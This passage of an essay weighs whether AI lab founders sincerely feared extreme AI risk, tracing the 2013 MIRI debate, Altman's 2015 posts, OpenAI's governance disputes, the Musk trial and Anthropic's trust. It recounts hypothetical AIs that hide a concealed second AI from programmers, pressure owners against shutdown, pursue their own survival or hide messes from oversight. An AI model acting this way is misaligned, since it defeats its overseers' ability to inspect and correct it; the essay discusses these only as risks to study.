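Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy. MIRI wanted to design "Friendly AI", meaning AI that shares human values, from the ground up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's research fellow and best-known thinker, doubted that anyone could add safety to a powerful system that others had built without it.

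Amodei's first remarks challenged this. He pointed out that researchers were already building systems that classify what they see, without paying attention to safety or being able to tell exactly what happens inside the systems. He was "skeptical that an AI that employed those kinds of methods would necessarily be dangerous". He could imagine such a system seeing things wrongly and then misbehaving, but he thought a capable AI would probably understand the limits of its own vision.

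Yudkowsky then described an AI that makes people happy while all it can do is make them smile, but that later becomes powerful enough to cover everything with smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He argued that it would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy to get them to smile, yet its programmers would have given it an absurdly crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happy people and smiley faces, and that the programmers would have misunderstood the AI because they had only seen it behave well.

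Amodei also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might fail in some other way first. An AI that grew up inside a computer game, for example, might carry false assumptions about everything outside the game. If so, there might be "some correlation" between whether an AI is safe and whether it works at all. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an AI could work without being safe. This is an important weakness in Amodei's argument, because an AI with an accurate picture of the world and a bad goal would pass the kind of test he had in mind.

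The two men eventually traced their main disagreement to transparency, meaning how easily people can see what an AI is doing and why. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to cure malaria and getting a design that hid a second AI under a label like "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei said he would be surprised if nobody caught this. The programmers could ask the first AI to predict what would happen with and without the hidden part, and at some point the predictions would diverge. He called transparency the "linchpin" of the debate. He asked whether researchers would need to care about it two, ten or a hundred times as much for "a much higher likelihood of a sane outcome". Yudkowsky answered that effort alone would be enough only if AI turned out to be easy to understand.

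Amodei accepted some of the argument for catastrophe. He agreed that an AI could in principle be very capable and care only about making paperclips, MIRI's standard example of a goal that would leave no room for people. He also agreed that, in a mathematical sense, most possible AIs would be like that. He thought an AI became dangerous when it included people's reactions to it in its plans. He accepted that an advisory system could be dangerous too, if it gave a series of good recommendations and then a catastrophic one.

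Amodei came closest to a rule for stopping when he replied to another of Yudkowsky's scenarios. In the scenario, an AI predicts that tiny machines will consume the Earth within 20 years, then claims that the same will happen if its owners switch it off. Amodei said they should switch it off anyway, unless they had very high confidence in its concepts, values and honesty.

In the transcript, Amodei never gives a probability of extinction or says that he expects AI to kill everyone. He described the value of Friendly AI as a separate field as one of the points under debate. We shouldn't read too much into this, because Karnofsky had called the meeting to air disagreements, and people in such a meeting spend little time on what they agree about. Still, the transcript shows that Amodei, then a young scientist, took the question seriously enough to spend much of a day on it, and thought the best-known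 pessimist was probably wrong about several important things. This is weaker evidence that he believed in extreme risk than a warning would be, but it is fairly good evidence that he wasn't pretending, since someone trying to impress MIRI would have agreed with it more.

Amodei was working at Google when he wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with five co-authors, including Steinhardt. The paper dealt with accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior that comes from poor design. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase to take the quickest route across the room, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one. Amodei and his co-authors wrote that people could discuss such accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence.

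This could mean that Amodei was not very worried about extinction, or that he wanted to reach researchers who would have dismissed a paper about it. The MIRI transcript is slight evidence for the second reading. In 2013 he told Yudkowsky that academics would work on safety if someone explained in ordinary English what the problem was and why it mattered. Three years later he wrote more or less that explanation with someone else who had been present at the conversation.

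In 2017, four years before he co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity, although he put this at the extreme end of a range of bad outcomes. This is the clearest of his early statements about extinction, but he was then a safety researcher at OpenAI, so his profession already depended on people taking the problem seriously.

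### Holden Karnofsky's doubts

Karnofsky never founded an AI company, but he later helped shape the frameworks. In January 2014 he was co-chief executive of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and his job included advising a philanthropist on where to give. On the 16th of that month he discussed existential risk with Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, and Yudkowsky, who also worked at MIRI (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). MIRI wanted more money to go to this cause.

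Karnofsky said that AGI, if it happened, was "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing". He thought existential risks in general had "really low probabilities". These remarks suggest that not everyone involved in these frameworks had feared extinction for a decade beforehand.

He did worry about catastrophe. He drew a curve of human living standards and control over the environment, which stayed flat for most of history and rose sharply after the Industrial Revolution. He argued that nobody really knew why the rise had begun, so nobody could be sure it would resume after a disaster of unprecedented scale. He therefore thought it a bit silly to separate risks that might kill everyone from those that might only wreck civilisation. He said a war or a pandemic could do lasting damage through unforeseen consequences.

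He also objected to the argument, made by some people in MIRI's circle, that even a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of future lives must outweigh every other good cause. Karnofsky refused to favor a worldview just because it involved the biggest made-up number, and preferred to give quite different worldviews closer to equal weight. Yudkowsky agreed that arguments from tiny probabilities were bad, but said the argument about AI wasn't one of them, because he put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%.

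Despite all this, Karnofsky called existential risk a "great opportunity" for donors because so few people were funding work on it. Yudkowsky asked him how much money he would need to control before he tried to do something about bioterrorism, nanotechnology or AI. Karnofsky answered that he would need less than Good Ventures, the foundation he was advising, already had. So a donor can put serious money into reducing a danger without thinking it likely, if the danger is large and hardly anyone else is working on it. A person could help write a frontier safety framework for the same reason.

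Karnofsky's view of catastrophe also fits some of the frameworks' content better than a fear of extinction does. Someone who thinks disasters short of extinction matter about as much as extinction would have no reason to set a policy's lowest threshold at extinction. However, Karnofsky had global damage in mind, and Anthropic's definition of catastrophe began at thousands of deaths.

Karnofsky had little to gain from sounding calm or alarmed about AI risk. MIRI hoped for support from people like him, so he had no need to flatter it, and he joked that he had a reputation as "Mr. X-Risk Troll". His candor makes his later change of mind more credible. By 2016, before he sat on any AI company's board, he had become far more worried and made AI risk a priority for his philanthropy.

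### Sam Altman's posts and his email to Musk

Altman's early warnings are the most dramatic. In March 2015 he was president of Y Combinator, which gives start-ups money and advice in return for shares. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported on March 6 that he had called for AI regulation in a blog post that week. OpenAI's founders did not announce the company until December.

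In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He wrote that the machine might wipe people out without being evil, because it was pursuing some other goal that needed resources they were using. He compared this to the way people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm.

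Altman based this on how programs learn. He said he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that a program given something to optimise, which he called a fitness function, often succeeds in a way that nobody predicted. Survival would help with many goals, so a program might come to pursue it even if nobody had asked it to. Progress might also look slow and then accelerate suddenly once software could improve itself. On whether people could survive all this, he wrote, "It may not be possible." He found it hard to have a strong opinion on whether this would happen in ten years or a hundred.

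Altman proposed in *Machine intelligence, part 2* that every government regulate the technology and that the United States create a new agency to do it. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond "a certain checkpoint", the rules could require developers to work only on computers cut off from any network, to have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and to let outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted that any of this would prevent anything except accidental errors, because he expected people to remain the weak point. He also wanted a rule that the first superhuman system must not harm humanity, and admitted that nobody knew how to implement it.

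Altman, who ran a start-up accelerator, had no obvious immediate profit to gain from proposing regulation. He said that technology was often over-regulated, and he expected investors to avoid companies that broke major laws, which could include companies he had backed. But he also wanted regulation to "speed up the good guys", asked for plenty of public research money for groups that complied, and thought American companies were so far ahead that they would keep their lead under a little regulation. Such rules would have benefited a well-connected founder starting a safety-minded laboratory, as Altman did later that year when he co-founded OpenAI.

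On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world and staff who would earn start-up-style pay if the project worked. He added that the project would support regulation. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

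Altman described the same danger in the email as in his posts, but he proposed a different remedy. In March he wanted governments to control whoever built superhuman AI, and by May he was proposing to build it himself. This change fits the third explanation, that self-interest distorts belief, but it came earlier than that explanation would suggest, because Altman did not yet have a company to protect. He may also have been responding honestly to his belief that nobody could stop AI and that Google was ahead.

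Not everyone who shared the fear thought this response followed from it. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex days after OpenAI's launch in 2015, criticised the plan to spread AI as broadly and evenly as possible. It opened with a story in which well-meaning elites send every household instructions for building a nuclear weapon, so that no country can monopolise the bomb, and both hemispheres blow up within a week.

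### Whether Altman echoed other people's fears

One objection to Altman's warnings is that he was repeating the fears of people he wanted to work with. In 2014, Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat and suggested government oversight. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator’s Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* noted that Altman's remarks followed recent comments by Musk and Bill Gates. Less than three months later, Altman proposed a joint project to Musk. In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman of exploiting his concern about AI to win his support.

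The posts contain further evidence of influence. Altman recommended Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which contains much of the same argument, as the best thing he had seen on the topic. He thanked seven people for reading drafts, among them Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)". Amodei joined OpenAI the following year. Altman had originally planned to write only about regulation, and added the post on why people should be afraid after showing drafts to a few readers, so he may have written his most famous sentence on extinction because one of them thought the argument needed it.

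However, Altman can't have been copying all of these readers. Karnofsky had said a year earlier that AGI would almost certainly turn out well, whereas Altman wrote that the good outcome was "not the default case". Nothing Amodei said to MIRI in 2013 was as alarming as the first post. If Altman was echoing anyone, Musk and Bostrom are better candidates. There is no sign that in March he had a definite plan to recruit Musk, and in his May email he was still asking whether such a project would be a good idea, but an ambitious investor might want to please Musk without having a plan.

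The email doesn't settle the matter either, because Altman sent it to the person whose fears he was supposedly imitating and asked for that person's help. Private statements are often more revealing than public ones because the speaker has no audience to impress, but here Altman had a reason to impress the recipient. A message to a friend with no interest in AI would be much better evidence.

Repeating a belief is also different from being persuaded of it. Most people who fear extinction from AI learned the argument from someone else, as most people do with climate change. Altman gave reasons, connected them to what he had seen as a student and disagreed with some of his readers. This looks more like persuasion than repetition, but a skilled salesman could have written the same post without believing it.

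In the previous section's invented example, an early warning raised even odds of sincerity to 3 to 1. If an insincere person with powerful friends to impress were twice as likely to give the warning as that example assumed, the odds would rise only to 1.5 to 1. Altman's posts would still be evidence of sincerity, but about half as strong.

The same doubt applies to the early record taken together. Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser all took part in the 2013 meeting and read Altman's drafts. Legg won a prize from the organisation that became MIRI. Their texts are therefore not fully independent evidence.

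### From an early warning to a later policy

We can't tell from a 2015 warning, even a sincere one, why a company published a policy in 2023. Altman's posts came almost nine years before OpenAI's framework, Amodei's conversation with MIRI almost ten years before Anthropic's, and Legg's thesis about sixteen years before Google DeepMind's. Over such periods people change their minds, and they also come under pressure from investors, competitors and officials. OpenAI adopted its Charter in 2018, between Altman's posts and the framework, but even a continuous record of belief would not show that belief caused the policy.

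Some of Altman's early ideas appear in OpenAI's 2023 framework. His checkpoint, beyond which developers would have to apply extra safeguards, works much like a threshold in the framework, and his periodic demonstrations for regulators resemble its tests of dangerous capabilities. But in 2015 he wanted a government agency to watch the companies and impose the safeguards. The framework had OpenAI judge its own models, without the outside enforcement that would have constrained the company most.

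At the 2013 meeting, Karnofsky said that people had sometimes agreed not to do certain things with a dangerous technology until everyone was ready, often with governments taking control. That is close to an if-then commitment, again with more outside control than the companies later accepted. These resemblances are only modest evidence that belief in extreme risk shaped the documents, because it is an obvious idea to test something dangerous and hold back until it is safe. Biological laboratories were doing this long before anyone at these companies wrote about AI.

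Legg's earlier views fit his company's framework less well. He had forecast 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AGI and ranked AI as the century's greatest risk. Yet the framework Google DeepMind published in May 2024 left misaligned AI for future versions. His view that nobody can secure a system without understanding how it works could explain the delay, but if he still believed both the forecast and the ranking, he had good reason to deal with misalignment straight away. Either he had changed his mind, or his views did not decide what went into the framework.

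It would have been hard to predict Anthropic's policy from Amodei's early views. Help with biological weapons became the policy's most detailed example, but in 2013 he had played down that kind of worry. He told MIRI that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund work in synthetic biology because of safety concerns, and that the people there were more concerned than he thought was justified. He was arguing, against Yudkowsky, that governments do act on dangers they understand, and he gave biology as an example of one they already understood. He must have become more worried about biology during the next ten years, perhaps because AI models improved.

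## The founding documents and what happened when they were tested

The founders risked little by discussing extinction before they had companies. Later they gave other people some power over what those companies could do, which is harder to fake. DeepMind's founders asked their buyer for an ethics board, OpenAI's set up a charity, and Anthropic's created a trust that could choose directors. *Decoding Intentions* calls this kind of commitment tying hands. It is good evidence that the founders believed in the risk only if somebody could hold them to those commitments.

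### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in 2019, in The Economist's magazine 1843, that the companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave this board control of any core AGI technology that DeepMind built. The agreement is good evidence that at least one of the founders took the danger seriously. A founder interested only in the price would probably not have used bargaining power to get it, and the founders had little reputation to gain from it because few customers, officials or researchers worried about AI in early 2014.

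Neither company announced who sat on the board. By later accounts, it met only once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk attended and was unimpressed, and by the end of the year he had co-founded a competing laboratory. Because the agreement was a private contract, no outsider could insist on a second meeting, and DeepMind's founders would have had to challenge their own parent company to get one.

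The founders also spent several years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they wanted a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google refused, and in April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. DeepMind had little leverage. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. The founders could have resigned, but they would have left the computers and most of the researchers behind.

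The failed talks are some evidence that the founders sincerely believed in the risk, because they kept asking for something that wouldn't obviously make them richer. But people who sell a company often want control of it back, whatever the company makes, and fear of AI is a respectable reason to give. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in 2023, so the framework of May 2024 came from a division of Google with no independent board.

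### OpenAI's charity and its Charter

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, about half a year after Altman proposed one in an email to Musk. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes in detail what the founders agreed. The nonprofit's legal purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The founders ruled out organising it for anyone's private gain and planned to make its technology open source for the public benefit.

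This legal purpose doesn't mention danger, but the founders also agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". Gonzalez Rogers included their fear of AI's "unconstrained potential" in a history that she described as largely undisputed. By then, Musk and Altman were fighting over billions of dollars and agreed about very little. But each wanted to look like the one who had stayed faithful to the mission, so neither had much reason to deny that the founders were afraid.

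A charity has no shareholders. Its directors decide whether it is serving its purpose, and if they fail, the state attorney general can take them to court. A donor can sometimes sue as well, as Musk did.

In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published its Charter. In it, OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity, and worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

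This was an if-then commitment, made five years before the frameworks, and it is hard to explain without a belief that racing to AGI could be disastrous. Ordinary start-ups don't promise to help a competitor that is about to beat them. But the promise was also easy to make, because few people in 2018 expected AGI within two years, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and had the right values. OpenAI said it owed its duty to humanity, which could not sue to enforce the promise. OpenAI doesn't seem ever to have invoked the clause, even though one of its closest competitors is a company that its former safety researchers founded.

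### The Microsoft deals

By 2017 the founders thought AGI would take more money than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which would limit what employees and investors could earn and put the mission ahead of their returns. Altman told Musk that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". But the limit was high enough that, according to the ruling on FindLaw, investors would collect more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received a share of what was left. The nonprofit's directors still controlled the subsidiary, but OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into it.

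Microsoft invested $1 billion that July for the right to up to $20 billion in profits. It added $2 billion in 2021 for up to $12 billion more, and $10 billion in 2023 for up to $60 billion, a ceiling that would rise by 20% a year from 2025.

According to Dario Amodei, a term in the 2019 agreement with Microsoft undid the Charter's promise to assist a safer rival. OpenAI could keep that promise only if it was free to join forces with the rival or hand over its models, and an investor with a right to refuse could prevent both. Gonzalez Rogers described other terms that would also have made the promise harder to keep. Microsoft became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's cloud computing and received the exclusive right to commercialise one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it.

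Amodei runs a rival company, so he isn't a neutral witness. Altman rejects the broader accusation that he and Microsoft took over a charity. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that he testified it was difficult "to even wrap my head around that framing", and argued that OpenAI could raise enough money only through a for-profit structure. That may well be true, but it would mean the founders promised in 2015 to build something a nonprofit couldn't afford.

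Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, noticed the tension before there was any deal. In March 2018, Altman described plans for a commercial venture, and Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine that they had paid to gather talented researchers so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### The dismissal of Altman

The nonprofit's directors could still dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of the six, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no further explanation. They also removed Brockman as chairman. Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion by then, had no vote.

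Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever signed their letter too. Altman was chief executive again by November 22, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. The board had the legal power the founders had designed for it, but it couldn't run OpenAI without the staff, and Microsoft was ready to hire them all.

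The employees' letter is limited evidence of their beliefs. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which gave them a strong reason to want Altman back. But someone who feared extinction could have signed too, because a mass move to Microsoft would have left the technology with a company that had no duty to humanity.

It is also unclear how much safety had to do with the dismissal. In 2024 Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection. The New York Times reported that the two had quarreled over *Decoding Intentions*, the paper on costly signals, which Altman thought was too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale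 to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to Altman's honesty in The New Yorker in April 2026. They drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, which they called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever and Amodei both left to start competing companies. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses how Altman has sold OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders as well as to investors. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy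 defended Altman's honesty at the Musk trial, telling jurors that the documents and "every other important witness" corroborated him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

Even if the memos are right, someone who is dishonest about one thing isn't necessarily dishonest about everything. A chief executive might mislead his directors because he doesn't take the danger seriously, or because he takes it so seriously that he won't let them interfere.

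### The restructuring of 2025

Altman had considered loosening the nonprofit's control well before the directors dismissed him. In February 2022 he sent Microsoft plans that included removing the nonprofit from "formal control". One reason was that a charity risks losing its status if it enriches private individuals. Investors later pressed for a change too. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for the money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would give up control.

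OpenAI reversed this in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Musk had already asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to block any conversion, and argued that the attorneys general might never approve one. She refused, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing. The attorneys general did not object to the version OpenAI completed in October 2025.

In that version, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. A Foundation committee can halt a release. Investors exchanged their capped returns for ordinary shares without a cap.

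These terms are stronger than those OpenAI proposed in December 2024, and state officials enforcing charity law probably did more to secure them than fear of AI did. But Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that the nonprofit's and the company's boards differ by only one person, and calls it "only a theoretical possibility" that the nonprofit would overrule the company.

### Brockman's diary

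Greg Brockman kept private notes while the founders argued about money in 2017, and Musk's lawyers obtained them for the lawsuit. They are unusually good evidence because Brockman didn't expect anyone else to read them.

On September 20, 2017, Musk told the others that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying, because otherwise he would be a fool paying for their start-up. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance. In his notes that month, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On November 6, after talking to Sutskever, he wrote that they "truly want the b-corp" (a public benefit corporation) and couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He wrote that turning OpenAI into a for-profit without Musk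 would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could take these notes to mean that Brockman intended to deceive Musk. But she was deciding only whether the claims should go to trial, and at that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the way most favorable to the person suing.

OpenAI denies that anyone lied. Its *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes longer extracts and argues that Musk's lawyers had removed the context. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on his terms, which included two more board seats for him. OpenAI says that Brockman's worry about lying was a reason not to accept, and that they never did. The extracts partly support this reading. In the same entry, Brockman ranked a b-corp with suitable controls first and a well-funded nonprofit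 second, and noted that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out". But Brockman also wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", which is hard to reconcile with a complete denial.

Brockman defended the entries in court as "very deeply personal writings that were never meant for the world to see", according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*. The news site Local News Matters reports that he said the line about a billion dollars described the outcome that would make his "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. He agreed that his stake was worth close to $30 billion and that he had paid nothing for it. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, he conceded that he had not, but said the mission had succeeded, since the nonprofit now had a stake worth as much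 as $200 billion.

The diary is strong evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich, but much weaker evidence about whether he feared AI. The published extracts are mostly about money, control and Musk, as we'd expect, since both sides chose them for a lawsuit about those subjects.

OpenAI's post also contains a more useful passage, in notes of a September 2017 call between Musk, Brockman and Sutskever. While they discussed what kind of company to set up, Sutskever suggested that its mission could be "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI", where "ex risk" presumably means existential risk. He said this in private, when a for-profit company was already likely. He could have been appealing to Musk's fears, but the remark is still one of the clearest signs that a founder connected extreme risk with the company's legal form.

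The same record is awkward for Musk. OpenAI says he demanded majority ownership and full control of the proposed for-profit, and that he said he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. According to notes of the September call, he himself proposed moving from a nonprofit to "B-corp or C-corp or something" that would still be essentially philanthropic.

### What the jury decided

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding mission and enriched themselves with Microsoft's help. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers called the case sour grapes from a man who wanted to damage a competitor. Musk had donated about $38 million and wanted the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion.

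On May 18, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The cut-off dates given in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted its finding and said substantial evidence supported it.

The jurors therefore decided nothing about motive. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure (Fortune, 2026), or on whether Altman and Brockman had profited by dropping the mission, a claim that both men disputed in court (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal,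 according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

The judge had not settled these questions earlier either. Fortune (2025) reported that she expected the case to depend on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use the money for a particular purpose. In March 2025 she called that question a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

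Even a full verdict would have been little evidence about belief in extreme risk, because whether someone misused a donation doesn't show whether they sincerely feared extinction. The jury did not decide a fraud claim, which would have required proof that the defendants meant to deceive, and any such deception would have been about OpenAI's structure rather than the danger of AI. Gonzalez Rogers also barred the word "extinction" from the expert testimony as prejudicial. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk, could tell jurors only about lesser dangers and about a race for AGI that might lead to "safety being a secondary consideration". He agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if one of Musk's companies was trying to build AGI.

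### Anthropic's founding and its trust

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. They gave up senior jobs at the laboratory that had just built GPT-3, then the best-known language model. This was a real sacrifice, though perhaps not a huge one, because researchers with their record could expect to find funding. By May 2021 they had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn.

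In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group had left OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal or because they objected to selling AI. He said the argument had been about how to do these things, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He could have thought that OpenAI had betrayed its Charter and still left for other reasons.

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023, Anthropic argued that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques would be nearly enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe was plausible, but a great deal of work could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety was essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic would collect evidence of this and warn others so that they could stop the development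 of dangerous AI.

The essay clearly states a belief in extreme risk, but it made no binding commitments. Anthropic did not set a test for deciding whether the world was a pessimistic one, or promise to close down if it was. It also argued that researchers needed access to the largest models to make them safe. Anthropic released Claude six days after publishing the essay.

Anthropic's legal form imposed more of a duty, though not a strict one. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They may therefore turn down profit for safety without breaching their duty to shareholders. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike that balance,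 so the public purpose can be enforced only by the investors who would pay for it. Members of the public whom the company endangers cannot sue over that balance.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust was supposed to deal with this problem. Anthropic published the details in September 2023, the same month as its Responsible Scaling Policy. The trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect their own successors. It holds a special class of shares that lets it choose one director at first and, as time passes and the company raises more money, a majority of the board. The trustees chose their first director, Jay Kreps, in May 2024 and a second, Reed Hastings, a year later. Directors chosen by the trustees could dismiss the chief executive once they held a majority.

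However, shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement if a large enough majority votes for it. Anthropic required a larger majority as the trust gained power, but did not at first reveal how large. It presented the trust as an experiment and said it wasn't yet ready to recommend it to others. The founders had a reason to want a way to override the trustees, since a handful of trustees could turn out to be foolish or hostile. Investors would want one for the same reason, and also to protect their money.

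The trustees don't seem to have opposed Anthropic's executives in public, so we can't yet tell how much power the trustees have. OpenAI's directors had no shareholders who could override them, and they still lost within a week. If Anthropic's staff sided with a dismissed chief executive and a rich investor offered to hire them all, the trustees would face the same problem.

### Belief and recruitment

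The founders of OpenAI knew that an unusual structure can attract people whom money alone won't. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk and the others that OpenAI could share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed. In the 2017 call, Musk said it was "absolutely vital" to tell the story of any change without losing the "moral high ground". A few months later Brockman promised him that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, because the moral high ground was its "biggest tool".

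OpenAI relied on high pay as well as its mission to recruit researchers. Its tax filings show that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was purely a nonprofit, and he said he had turned down much larger offers. David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, testified that people who work for nonprofits customarily accept lower pay because of the mission. OpenAI's founders eventually concluded that they couldn't hire the best researchers for lower pay.

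Recruitment and belief are largely compatible explanations, though. A promise to put humanity first mostly attracts people who think humanity is in danger, or at least that AI will matter enormously. Even a cynical founder who used the mission only to hire would soon have many employees who believed in it, some of whom would write safety policies and resign when the company ignored those policies. Their beliefs may matter as much as the founder's in explaining why the frameworks exist. But this effect weakens as a company grows and high pay brings in people who care less about the mission.

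A founder who wanted a structure only to help with recruiting would need it to look strict, but wouldn't need it to demand any sacrifice from him. A founder who feared extinction should also want it to work, and should resist weakening it when it does demand sacrifices. DeepMind's founders do fairly well on this test, since they kept asking for more outside control after the first attempt failed, though they stayed when Google said no. OpenAI's leaders do worse. They raised the possible returns to investors, planned to remove the nonprofit from control, and kept it there only after attorneys general intervened. Each time they argued that the mission needed the money. We'd expect that argument from people whose beliefs had shifted to suit their interests, but also from honest people who had badly underestimated what AGI would cost.

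Anthropic's founders had watched all this from the inside, yet they still wrote a shareholder override into their trust. Investors might not have funded the company without it. If so, the override was a concession the founders made to keep competing, much as Altman says the for-profit structure was for OpenAI.

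## Who wrote the frameworks, and what prompted them

Anthropic published the first of the three frameworks, but the idea came from ARC Evals, a small group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 the group worked out what it called a responsible scaling policy and encouraged companies to adopt one. ARC Evals was then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. ARC Evals later became independent and changed its name to METR.

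The main designers of the framework idea had already written about AI taking control from humanity. But they designed it so that people without that fear could accept it too, so adopting a framework is weak evidence of what a company's leaders believed.

### The idea of responsible scaling

ARC Evals, now METR, explained the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on September 26, 2023. It wanted each developer to decide which capabilities it could not yet handle safely, what protections it would need, how it would test for those capabilities, whether it would pause if its protections fell behind, and how others could check that it kept its commitments. The group credited Christiano with much of the "intellectual content and design" and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

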